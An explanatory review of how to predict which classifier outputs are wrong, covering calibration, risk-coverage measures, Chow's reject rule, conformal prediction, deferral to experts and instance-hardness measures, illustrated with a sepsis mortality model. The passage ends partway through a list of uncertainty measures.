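# Predicting which classifier outputs are wrong: case difficulty, abstention and deferral to experts

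## The problem and how success is measured

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as X-rays into "fracture" or "no fracture", or patient records into "dies within 30 days" or "survives". Every classifier in practical use gets some cases wrong, and the people who rely on it would like to know which ones. Research on this problem is called misclassification detection or selective classification. The usual approach gives each answer a score, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and uses it to decide which answers to show, which to withhold and which cases to hand to a person. Most systems base this score on the classifier's own probability. Other methods base it on signs that the case is difficult, such as mixed outcomes among similar cases, a lack of similar cases, or features that point to different classes.

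### A sepsis model and one patient

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Predicting 30-days mortality for MIMIC-III patients with sepsis-3* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis at one Boston hospital to build models that predict who will die within 30 days. 889 of the patients (19.5%) did. The best model used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and eleven variables, including urine output, lactate and age. For a random pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk about 86% of the time.

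A model's overall accuracy is little help to a doctor deciding how far to trust its prediction for one patient. A rule that predicts "survives" for everybody would have been right on 80.5% of this cohort and would have missed all 889 deaths. Even a useful model's accuracy averages over predictions that differ widely in reliability. *Early sepsis mortality prediction model based on interpretable machine learning approach* reports a later XGBoost model that was right on 77.7% of patients. It identified 81.8% of the deaths, and its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of "dies" predictions that were right, was 0.551. These figures imply that only about 42% of its "dies" predictions were right, compared with about 95% of its "survives" predictions.

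Most classifiers compute a numerical score, such as a probability, before choosing a class. If the sepsis model estimates a patient's risk of death at 0.30, it predicts "survives", and its predicted probability (the probability it gives to the class it chose) is 0.70. One minus the predicted probability, here 0.30, is the simplest estimate of the chance that the prediction is wrong. With two classes, this estimate is highest when the predicted probability is close to 0.5.

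### Calibration and ranking

Predicted probabilities can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. For example, if it assigns a probability of 80% to its answers for a group of patients, 80% of those answers should be right. They rank well if wrong answers get lower probabilities than right ones.

A model can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) stresses that calibration describes groups of patients, and a model that reports the population average to everyone is perfectly calibrated. In the Boston cohort, such a model would give every patient a 19.5% risk of death and predict survival with 80.5% confidence. It would be right for 80.5% of patients, but its 889 wrong answers would have the same confidence as its 3,670 right ones, so the doctor could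 not tell them apart.

Conversely, a model can be badly overconfident and still give probabilities that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is wrong on a quarter of its patients and assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its probabilities are far too high, but a cut-off between the two values removes every error.

A hospital that wants to withhold the riskiest tenth of a model's answers only needs to rank them by risk. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines how calibration methods affect this ranking. Many apply an increasing function to the scores, which changes their values but not their order, so the hospital would withhold the same answers. Temperature scaling, the most common method for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them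 into probabilities. This preserves the order when there are two classes and can swap some cases when there are more, but the effect is small. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration for three different networks but left their shortfall against a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most. Histogram binning makes the ranking worse because it gives every score in a wide interval the same value, leaving the choice among those cases to chance.

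Calibration matters when someone sets the cut-off at a specific probability of error. The rule "withhold the answer if the chance of error exceeds 20%" requires predicted probabilities that match observed error rates. So does Chow's rule, which weighs the chance of error against the penalty for giving no answer.

### The terms

The definitions below all use the sepsis model, on an imagined night with 200 patients.

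- A risk score is any number meant to rank cases by the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.55 gets a higher risk score than one with 0.95, if the score comes from the probability.
- Abstention means withholding the classifier's answer on a case. For 40 of the 200 patients the screen shows no forecast.
- Deferral means passing a case to a human expert, whose answer then counts. The 40 records go to an intensive-care consultant, and the consultant's forecast goes into the notes.
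- Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier answers. Here it is 160 out of 200, or 80%.
- Selective risk is the error rate on the cases the classifier does answer. If 16 of the 160 forecasts are wrong, it is 10%.

The classifier answers if the risk score is at most an adjustable threshold t and abstains otherwise. Lowering t lowers the coverage. Much of the literature instead uses a confidence score, where high values mean a safe answer, so the classifier answers if the score is at least the threshold.

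Abstention leaves the doctor where she would have been without the model. With deferral, the result depends on how good the expert is on the cases the model scored as risky, which selective risk excludes.

### Ten cases, worked through

In an example with ten patients sorted from highest to lowest risk score, the classifier was wrong on the three ranked 1, 2 and 5.

The error AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. The errors at ranks 1 and 2 are each above all seven right answers, and the error at rank 5 is above five of them. That gives 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 pairs in the correct order, and 19/21 is about 0.90. A useless score would get 0.5 on average and a perfect one 1. The error AUROC is different from the 86 in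 100 that Hou and colleagues measured, which is about how well a model separates deaths from survivals, because a model can do that well without indicating which of its answers are wrong.

Now let the classifier abstain on the riskiest patients, one after another.

| Answers withheld | Coverage | Errors among the remaining answers | Selective risk | Selective risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
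| 0 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |

Abstaining on the top three lowers coverage to 70% and the error rate from 3 in 10 to 1 in 7. Three patients then get no forecast, including one whose forecast would have been correct.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010). Rejecting more cases lowers the error rate only when the classifier is wrong more often on the rejected cases than on those that remain. In the table, selective risk rises as coverage falls from 80% to 60%, because the answers for the patients at ranks 3 and 4 were correct and withholding them leaves the remaining error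 in a smaller group. The last column shows the benchmark that Rabanser and Papernot use, in which the ranking is perfect. A classifier with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking makes no errors at any coverage up to 70%. The gap between the classifier's curve and the benchmark at a given coverage is the part of the error rate that a better ranking could remove.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to errors with a low risk score. For example, the error at rank 5 adds 1/10 to the selective risk at full coverage but 1/6 at 60% coverage. They instead divide the number of undetected errors by the total number of cases, answered or not. For the ten patients, this gives 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 0%, and these values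 never rise as coverage falls. In a benchmark with six data sets and thirteen ways of scoring confidence, switching to this measure changed the ranking of the methods on five of the data sets.

Traub and colleagues also criticize error AUROC for ignoring how accurate the classifier is. If each correctly classified patient in the example were replaced by ten copies, there would be 70 right answers and three wrong ones. The base error rate (the error rate before any abstention) would drop from 30% to about 4%, but the error AUROC would stay at 19/21. This is a drawback when choosing a whole system, but not when comparing two risk scores on the answers of one classifier, since the errors are the same under both.

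### Precision, recall and the base error rate

Many studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision here is the share of flagged cases that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the rank of each error. In the ten-case example, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87. With the ten copies of each correct case, the third error moves from rank 5 to rank 23, its precision falls to 3/23, and the average falls to 0.71. The ranking is no worse by error AUROC, but more correct cases now rank above the third error.

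The area means little without its baseline, which is the area a random score would get. In a large data set, that baseline equals the classifier's error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) therefore points out that a higher area can come from better detection of errors or from a classifier that makes more of them. The baseline also depends on whether the score is used to find wrong answers or right ones. In the ten-case example, it is 0.30 for wrong answers and 0.70 for right ones, which is why *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) stresses the need to state which class counts as positive.

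Comparing precision-recall areas across classifiers can mislead when their error rates differ, because a random score's area equals the error rate. In *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, Houston and Cosma (2023) rebuilt the sepsis cohort of Hou and colleagues, trained ten kinds of classifier on it and computed a risk score from the difficulty of each patient. The score's precision-recall area was 0.45 for the errors of a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between the classes) and 0.36 for the errors of XGBoost. These areas were 0.08 and 0.18 higher than a random score's, which implies base error rates of about 37% and 18%. The score was therefore barely better than chance on the support vector machine but reached twice the chance level on XGBoost. Its error AUROC was also higher on XGBoost, at 0.74 against 0.61.

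Studies usually compute all of these measures by counting a missed death and a false alarm as one error each. Rabanser and Papernot say their analysis would need extending where some errors do more harm than others, as is nearly always the case in medicine. A low chance of error also doesn't mean that the patient is safe. Humpherys and Jones imagine a patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is reflux, at 52%, while heart attack and other serious causes together account for 30%. In their example, only 0.1% of patients who really have reflux die of the episode, but this patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest is 5.6%, even though "reflux" may still be the correct answer.

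### Two kinds of doubt

Uncertainty about a case can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much similar data one collects. For example, two sepsis patients may have the same age, lactate and urine output, yet only one of them dies. More records with the same measurements would not distinguish them, though a new kind of measurement might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little similar data. For example, a patient may have sepsis and a rare metabolic disease when the training data include only two patients with both conditions.

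Epistemic uncertainty shows up as instability: a patient's estimated risk would change if the model were rebuilt using a different sample from the same population. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 54-year-old with a brain injury whose estimated risk of a bad outcome is 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. In the paper's simulations with small development samples, estimates for the same person could range from 0 to 1. The paper also notes that estimates are less stable for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics.

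A single predicted probability does not show this instability. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) resampled a heart-disease data set 1,000 times, fitted a model to each sample and compared the predictions for two patients across the models. The first patient had an estimated risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the second had a risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. Although the first patient's risk is closer to 50%, Kompa and colleagues would flag the second, whose estimate varies more from model to model.

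The answer for the second patient is not necessarily more likely to be wrong. Answers with an unstable 65% confidence may still be correct 65 times in 100 across all the patients who receive them, in which case the instability doesn't help predict errors. The same doubt applies to every score based on instance hardness, which is how likely classifiers in general are to get a case wrong. Rabanser and Papernot describe a direct check in which a second model is trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model predicts them no better than the classifier's own confidence does, there is little ranking error left to remove.

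A hardness score can catch errors that the predicted probability misses only if harder cases are misclassified more often than easier ones with the same probability. For example, a classifier may give two patients on a ward the same 80% probability of survival. One resembles hundreds of earlier patients whose illnesses took much the same course, while the other resembles patients of whom nearly half died. If, at that same 80%, forecasts for patients like the second are wrong more often than forecasts for patients like the first, the hardness score carries information about error that the probability does not.

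## What theory says about the best risk score

If some forecasts with a predicted probability of 80% are wrong more often than others, 80% must be the wrong figure for some of them. The theory of abstention starts from the assumption that every predicted probability is right.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule for when to abstain in 1957, in work on character recognition, and developed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and abstaining a loss of c. Let p be the true probability of the most likely class, meaning the share of all patients with exactly this record who belong to it. Answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

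With c = 0.2, the sepsis model should abstain on every patient whose true risk of death lies between 0.20 and 0.80. For a patient at 0.30, answering "survives" has an expected loss of 0.30, while abstaining has a loss of 0.20. For a patient at 0.12, answering has the lower expected loss. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model with c above 0.5 would never abstain. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule doesn't require the exact probability. At c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.80.

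Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose a hospital raises the highest chance of error it accepts from 0.10 to 0.12, and the model now answers for 50 more patients. Each of these patients has an error chance between 0.10 and 0.12, so the change adds between five and six wrong answers on average. Adding up these steps from a threshold of zero gives the total error rate without any recorded outcomes, but only if the probabilities are correct.

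### Why hardness adds nothing to true probabilities

Chow's rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each patient, so no other rule based on the same record can have a lower total expected loss. Adding a hardness score computed from that record and the training data cannot reduce the loss further, because the true probability is already conditioned on the whole record and does not depend on whether the patient's neighbors had mixed outcomes.

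The true error chance is also the best score for ranking cases. Suppose one patient's answer has a true error chance of 0.10 and another's has 0.30, but a hardness score rates the first patient as harder. Withholding the first answer instead of the second adds 0.20 expected errors to the answers the doctor sees. Any departure from the order of the true error chances adds expected errors in this way, except between tied cases, where it makes no difference. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, state the result in terms of coverage. With true probabilities, ranking by the top class's probability rejects the fewest cases at every level of risk.

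A calibrated model can still be wrong about the chance of error for individual patients, so a hardness score can add useful information. Suppose 100 patients all get a predicted probability of 80%, but the true chance of error is 10% for 50 of them and 30% for the other 50. The model is perfectly calibrated on this group, since 20 of its 100 answers are wrong on average. With c = 0.25, Chow's rule applied to the 80% figure answers for everyone, for an expected loss of 20. If a hardness score identified the 50 harder patients, the model could abstain on them for a loss of 12.5 and make 5 errors on average on the rest, for a total of 17.5.

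### When a second model can find the errors

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this kind of gain. They compare two ways of estimating the loss, the penalty for a prediction once the outcome is known. The first treats the predicted probability as correct, so a prediction of 80% has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The second uses another model, whose inputs are the prediction and the patient's record. This model's advantage is how much it lowers the mean squared error of the loss estimate.

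The theorem relates this advantage to multicalibration, which requires probabilities to match outcomes within many subgroups, not just overall. The multicalibration error is the largest average gap between outcomes and predictions over a chosen family of weighted subgroups. This error is at least half the best advantage, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger family of second models. A second model can therefore beat the face-value estimate only if the classifier's probabilities don't match outcomes in some subgroup, and a large error guarantees that some second model in the larger family will beat it.

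The subgroups' weights in the theorem depend on the loss function. A prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so miscalibration at 0.5 has no effect on the squared loss. It does matter for counting wrong labels, because patients who all get 0.5 may have true risks anywhere from 0 to 1, and a hardness score could then separate right labels from wrong ones very well. Gollakota and colleagues extend the theorem to other losses, including those of plain classifiers, under mild assumptions.

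Developers who find a subgroup where the probabilities are off can use it to correct them. If a hardness score detects errors that the predicted probability misses, they could feed the score into the classifier to get better probabilities, and the score would then detect fewer additional errors. In tests on two sets of bank customers' records, Gollakota and colleagues found that such a score had a negligible advantage over models that were already well calibrated, such as logistic regression and random forests. A separate score is still useful to a hospital that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it.

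The limit disappears when the second model has information that the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of an X-ray model trained on images from several hospitals. A hospital using it may also have the patient's history and a doctor's observations. Even if the model's probabilities are correct given the image alone, they may be wrong once the history is also considered. Most hardness scores use only the classifier's own inputs, so they cannot benefit from extra information.

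### How probabilities go wrong

One cause is a model of the wrong form. Suppose deaths are common among patients with very low or very high temperatures, but the model only allows risk to rise with temperature. It will give the coldest patients a low risk. A score based on the outcomes of similar patients would flag them, because many patients like them died when the model predicted survival. Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of form on artificial data in which two classes make interlocking crescents. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, fell further short of a perfect ranking than a small neural network did.

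The shortfall from a perfect ranking can be divided into five parts: noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model's form, errors in ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the population. A new risk score on an existing classifier mainly affects the ranking errors and cannot remove the noise in the outcomes.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the best rejection rule in terms of the divergence between the estimated and true class probabilities. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the expected loss on a case is the unavoidable loss plus this divergence. For a patient whose true risk is 0.5, a model that estimates 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69. A model that estimates 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 comes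 from its mistaken confidence.

A changed population is another cause. A sepsis model developed where one patient in five dies will probably overstate the risk at a hospital with milder cases. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that models well calibrated on their original population can become badly miscalibrated on a new one. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking also got worse. Error rates after abstention moved further from the ideal when they corrupted photographs increasingly severely, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital.

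Distance from the training cases may reveal such a change if the new patients look different, but not if they look the same and now respond to a new treatment. In that case, a score based on neighbors' outcomes would follow the same outdated pattern as the classifier.

Fisch and colleagues train a second network to withhold predictions whose probabilities are likely to be inaccurate, whether or not the predicted class is right. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The answer "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor who knows the figure is 30% might choose different care. They train the network on altered copies of the training data to prepare it for changes in population. The network reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with simpler rules such as withholding low-confidence predictions. They give no guarantee for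 kinds of change they did not simulate.

### Too little data

Sparse data is the third cause, and it calls for a change to Chow's rule. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, describe the Bayesian version, which weights each model in a family of possible models according to the data and a prior assumption, then averages their probabilities. Applying Chow's rule to the averaged probability minimizes the expected loss from errors and abstentions.

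When probabilities are averaged over plausible models, an estimate on which the models disagree is no more likely to be wrong than one of the same value on which they agree. For example, two patients may both have an averaged risk of death of 0.5. For the first, all the models give 0.5. For the second, half the weight is on models that give 0.1 and half on models that give 0.9. A prediction of death or survival has a 50% chance of being wrong for either patient.

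A better model could reduce errors on only one of the two patients. A predictor that used the true risk would still be wrong half the time on the patient at 0.5, on whom the models agree, but only 10% of the time on the other, on whom they disagree. Franc and Paplham define regret as the actual expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. It is 0 for the first patient and 0.4 for the second. They propose abstaining when regret is above a set cost, and prove that this rule minimizes regret plus the cost of abstaining.

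In the worked example, a model predicts a number from an input x. The noise is lowest near x = −8, but the training inputs cluster around 0. If the data-generating process is fully known, a rule that limits expected squared error to 1 permits predictions only for x between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one in a thousand inputs. The regret rule, based on ten training examples, permits predictions near the training inputs, where the outcomes are noisier but the fitted line is estimated more precisely.

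Error AUROC is therefore the wrong test for a score designed to detect regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measures risk and regret separately, and tests an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by how well it identifies actual regret.

Sparsity can still help predict errors when a classifier reports the probability from one fitted model instead of averaging over models, as most classifiers in use do. Suppose the model gives its answer for the patient with sepsis and a rare metabolic disease a 90% probability of being correct, while an average over all plausible models would give 70%. The chance of error is then 30% according to the average, not 10%, and a score that counts similar cases could indicate the difference.

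### Can recalibration change the ranking?

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. This is true when recalibration applies an increasing function to the confidence score. But with two classes, developers often recalibrate the probability of one class, such as death, and an increasing function of that probability can reverse how cases rank by risk of error.

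| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of death | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Predicted label, with a raw cut-off of 0.5 | survives | dies |
| Raw distance from 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Recalibrated probability of death | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| True chance that the label is wrong | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The recalibrated probabilities are the true ones here, and the labels stay the same. The recalibration is increasing, since Patient 2 has the higher risk of death before and after. Patient 1's raw probability is closer to 0.5, which makes Patient 1's label look more likely to be wrong. In fact, Patient 2's label has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for Patient 1's. If the doctor can withhold only one answer, she should withhold Patient 2's, but using the raw score she would withhold Patient 1's.

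The reversal occurs because a higher probability of death means a higher risk of error for patients labeled "survives" but a lower risk for those labeled "dies". A strictly increasing recalibration keeps the order of risk within each group, but it can change how patients in one group rank against those in the other. Such a change is likely when the raw model generally overstates the probability of death, as it does for these two patients.

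The common claim therefore holds in these situations:

- The recalibration is a strictly increasing function of the confidence in the chosen label.
- It is a strictly increasing function of one class's probability and treats the two classes symmetrically, so that if 0.7 becomes 0.6, 0.3 becomes 0.4. Temperature scaling with two classes meets this condition.
- All the cases being compared have the same predicted label, and the recalibration is strictly increasing.

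It can fail with the ties and multi-class swaps described earlier, and also when the function is asymmetric and the cases have different labels. Separate cut-offs for "survives" and "dies" would make much the same correction without recalibration. A study that compares a hardness score only with the raw distance from 0.5 may therefore credit hardness with a gain that recalibration could have achieved.

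### What can be guaranteed

A hospital may want a guarantee that no more than, say, 5% of the answers it sees are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied an idealized setting in which outcomes contain no noise and the model can represent the true rule. According to Rabanser and Papernot's summary, such a model can reach the ideal trade-off between accuracy and coverage with unlimited data. Medical outcomes are noisy, so we can infer little about the sepsis model from this result.

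Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) offered a more practical method, which Lin and colleagues use as a baseline. It takes a trained classifier and a target error rate, and uses held-out cases to pick the confidence threshold. The bound on selective risk depends on how many of those cases the classifier answers. A model with a true selective risk of 3% would make no mistakes on 100 answered patients about one time in 20, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048. A result of no mistakes on 100 answered patients therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. Choosing the threshold on the same patients makes the result look better than it is, so a strict bound needs a correction or another held-out set.

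If deaths are rare enough, a model can also meet a limit on its overall error rate while missing every death. Lin and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each class. On sleep recordings, chest X-rays and heart tracings, this brought the error rates for individual classes 35 to 88% closer to their targets than the baseline methods did.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution of the data. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply it to abstention with two classes. For a new sepsis patient it works like this:

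1. The user chooses an error level, such as 10%, and a measure of how strange a case is compared with earlier ones. One such measure is the distance to the nearest patient with the same outcome.
2. The method provisionally labels the new patient "dies" and computes the share of cases that are at least as strange. It repeats this for "survives".
3. It keeps every label whose share is above 10%.

The set of remaining labels contains the true label with 90% probability, whatever measure of strangeness the user chose. The model answers if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise. If both labels remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, the case is unlike the earlier ones under either label.

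However, the 10% error rate is an average over all patients, and the rate among the answers is different, because a set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is. Suppose that 1,000 patients produce 500 single-label sets, 480 double sets and 20 empty ones. The method makes 100 errors on average, and 20 of them are the empty sets. The other 80 are among the 500 single-label answers, an error rate of 16%. In general, the error rate among the answers is the chosen error level minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of single-label sets.

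This formula is exact when the system receives each patient's outcome before forecasting the next. In practice, a hospital would use a fixed calibration set and forecast for many patients at once. The guarantee then needs a second parameter to account for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers left out this parameter, so their error rates were approximately right only for large calibration sets.

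A poor measure of strangeness can make the method abstain very often. On a set of 1,055 chemical compounds, a nearest-neighbor measure produced single-label sets for at most about 40% of cases, so the classifier had to abstain on the rest. A good hardness measure could let it answer for more of these compounds, though the 90% guarantee for the sets holds without one.

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration and new cases is equally probable. This assumption fails if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients or changes its treatment of sepsis. The guarantees are also averages, so a 5% error rate over all answered patients is compatible with a 20% error rate among those with a rare disease.

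### When to pass a case to an expert

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every abstention. With deferral, the loss depends on the expert. Let m and h be the classifier's and the expert's chances of error on a case, and let k be the loss from asking the expert, in units where an error has a loss of 1. Keeping the classifier's answer has an expected loss of m, and referral has an expected loss of h + k. The hospital should refer the case when h + k is less than m. If h + k is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule with an abstention loss c equal to h + k.

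When experts have time for only a few cases, the hospital should refer those with the largest m − h, as long as it exceeds k. Suppose there is one referral slot, there are two cases, and k is zero. On case A, the model's chance of error is 0.40 and the expert's is 0.45. On case B, the model's is 0.20 and the expert's is 0.05.

| Case referred | Expected errors on A | Expected errors on B | Total |
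|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A perfect risk score would rank A first, but referring A would be worse than referring nobody. Referring B removes a quarter of the expected errors and is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.15. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the classifier handles the easy cases and people take the difficult ones. This works if the expert's error rate is about the same on all cases, or at least rises more slowly than the model's, but not if the cases that are hard for the model are just as hard for the expert.

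Why a case is difficult therefore matters more for deferral than for abstention. The two earlier patients both have an averaged risk of 0.5. For one, the plausible models all agree on 0.5, and an expert with the same information can do no better than the classifier. For the other, the models are split between 0.1 and 0.9. An expert who has treated the rare disease may know which is right, so referral could cut the chance of error from 0.5 to 0.1. A score for lack of similar cases could distinguish the two patients even though their predicted probabilities are identical.

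To apply the rule, the hospital has to estimate h for each case, which requires records of what experts decided and what happened afterwards. If the records cover only cases that doctors chose to refer, the estimates for all other patients are extrapolations. Fisch and colleagues point to Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for selection methods designed around an expert.

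## Measuring how hard a single case is

A hospital that wants to withhold predictions for its hardest cases, or refer those cases to experts, needs a difficulty score for each case. The standard definition of difficulty requires knowing a case's true class, so it has to change before a doctor can use it for a patient whose outcome is not yet known.

### Instance hardness

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier set out the definition in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* (2014). For one trained model, the hardness of a case with record x and true class y is one minus the probability that the model gives to y. This depends heavily on the model, so they average over a pool of n different algorithms:

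IH(x, y) = 1 − [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + pₙ(y | x)] / n

Here p₁(y | x) is the probability that the first algorithm gives to the true class, and likewise for the other algorithms. Suppose a sepsis patient died within 30 days, and three algorithms gave death probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so the patient's hardness is 0.6. A cruder version uses the fraction of algorithms that were wrong. Two of the three predicted survival, so the hardness is 0.67.

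Ideally the average would cover every possible model, weighted by how probable each one is given the training data. Nobody can compute that, so Smith and colleagues gave equal weight to nine algorithms. They chose the nine by grouping 20 common algorithms that tended to make the same predictions and taking one from each group. The pool includes a decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network, a nearest-neighbor classifier and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. A different pool would give somewhat different hardness values.

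Each algorithm classified only cases held out of its training data. Of more than 190,000 cases from 64 data sets, 17.5% were misclassified by at least half of the nine algorithms, and 2.3% by all nine. Only 38.3% were classified correctly by every algorithm every time.

### Cheaper measures and the role of overlap

This calculation required training 28,750 models, and the result doesn't explain why a case is hard. Smith and colleagues therefore proposed simpler measures, each tied to a possible cause. Several use a decision tree, which sorts cases by questions such as "is lactate above 4?". The cases that end up in the same place form a leaf, which the paper calls a disjunct. Pruning a tree removes the splits that help least.

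| Measure | Calculation | Needs the case's true class? |
|---|---|---|
| k-disagreeing neighbors | Share of the k most similar cases whose class differs from the case's own | Yes |
| Disjunct size | (Cases in the same leaf of an unpruned tree − 1) / (cases in the largest leaf − 1) | No |
| Disjunct class percentage | Share of cases in the same leaf of a pruned tree that have the case's own class | Yes |
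| Tree depth | Number of splits from the top of the tree to the case's leaf | No |
| Class likelihood | Probability of each feature value within the true class, multiplied over all features | Yes |
| Class likelihood difference | Class likelihood for the true class minus the highest one for any other class | Yes |
| Minority value | 1 − (size of the case's class / size of the largest class) | Yes |
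| Class balance | Share of all cases in the case's class − 1 / (number of classes) | Yes |

K-disagreeing neighbors correlated most strongly with hardness, with a rank correlation of 0.875 (1 would mean the same order). Class likelihood was next at −0.782, which is negative because likely cases are easy. The two measures of class size reached 0.54 and 0.43, and tree depth reached 0.34 or 0.51, depending on pruning. Smith and colleagues conclude that the main cause of hardness is class overlap, where cases of different classes have similar features. A weighted sum of all the measures reached 0.938, so overlap is not the only cause.

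Part of this result follows from the choice of algorithms. The pool includes a five-nearest-neighbor classifier, whose score for the true class is one minus the share of the five neighbors that belong to other classes. But k-disagreeing neighbors also correlated at 0.852 with hardness computed from the random forest alone and at 0.764 with hardness from the neural network alone, and neither algorithm looks up neighbors. The finding about overlap therefore doesn't depend on the shared use of neighbors.

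The correlation for k-disagreeing neighbors varied between data sets, from 0.085, on a set of mushrooms that the algorithms found very easy, to 0.935. For the passengers of the *Titanic* it was only 0.356, while the correlation for disjunct class percentage was −0.888. *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* (2022), a review, also describes overlap as the most harmful property of data for classification, but it cites Smith and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

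Rare classes make the problem worse. Cases outside the largest class had an average hardness of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for cases in it. Smith and colleagues argue that imbalance does little harm by itself but magnifies the effect of overlap. When a few patients in a group of similar sepsis patients die and many survive, most algorithms predict survival for all of them, so the patients who die are the hard cases.

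### Why most of these measures fail on a new patient

Six of the eight measures, and instance hardness, can be computed only once the case's true class is known. For example, we can't count how many neighbors had a different outcome from a new patient until we know that patient's outcome.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the pool gives both an average death probability of 0.3. If one dies and the other survives, the hardness value is 0.7 for the patient who died and 0.3 for the survivor, but any measure computed before the outcomes are known must be the same for both.

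*Instance Hardness*, part of the documentation for the software library DESlib, describes both kinds of calculation. One function computes k-disagreeing neighbors and requires the class of every case it scores. Another scores new cases using only the labels of neighboring training cases, and the documentation describes its result as the hardness of the region around the case.

Some medical work measures hardness only for labeled cases and uses a different measure for new patients. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) remove training cases whose instance hardness is above a threshold and fit a classifier to the rest. For a new patient, they withhold the prediction if the classifier's calibrated probability is too low. They warn that the filter can discard rare cases a doctor would want the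 model to learn from, and report that such filtering sometimes worsened predictions on new data in their earlier work.

### Using the predicted class

Three of the four measures in König, Hoos and van Rijn's *Towards Algorithm-Agnostic Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) use the class that the classifier predicts in place of the unknown true class.

- k-disagreeing neighbors is the share of the k most similar training cases whose class differs from the prediction. If the prediction is "ill" and three of the five nearest patients were ill and two were well, it is 2/5.
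- k-disagreeing classifiers is the share of a set of other classifiers that predict a different class. If nine out of twelve predict "well" against the model's "ill", it is 0.75. König and colleagues used every classifier in an automated machine-learning package that got at least 60% of the test cases right.
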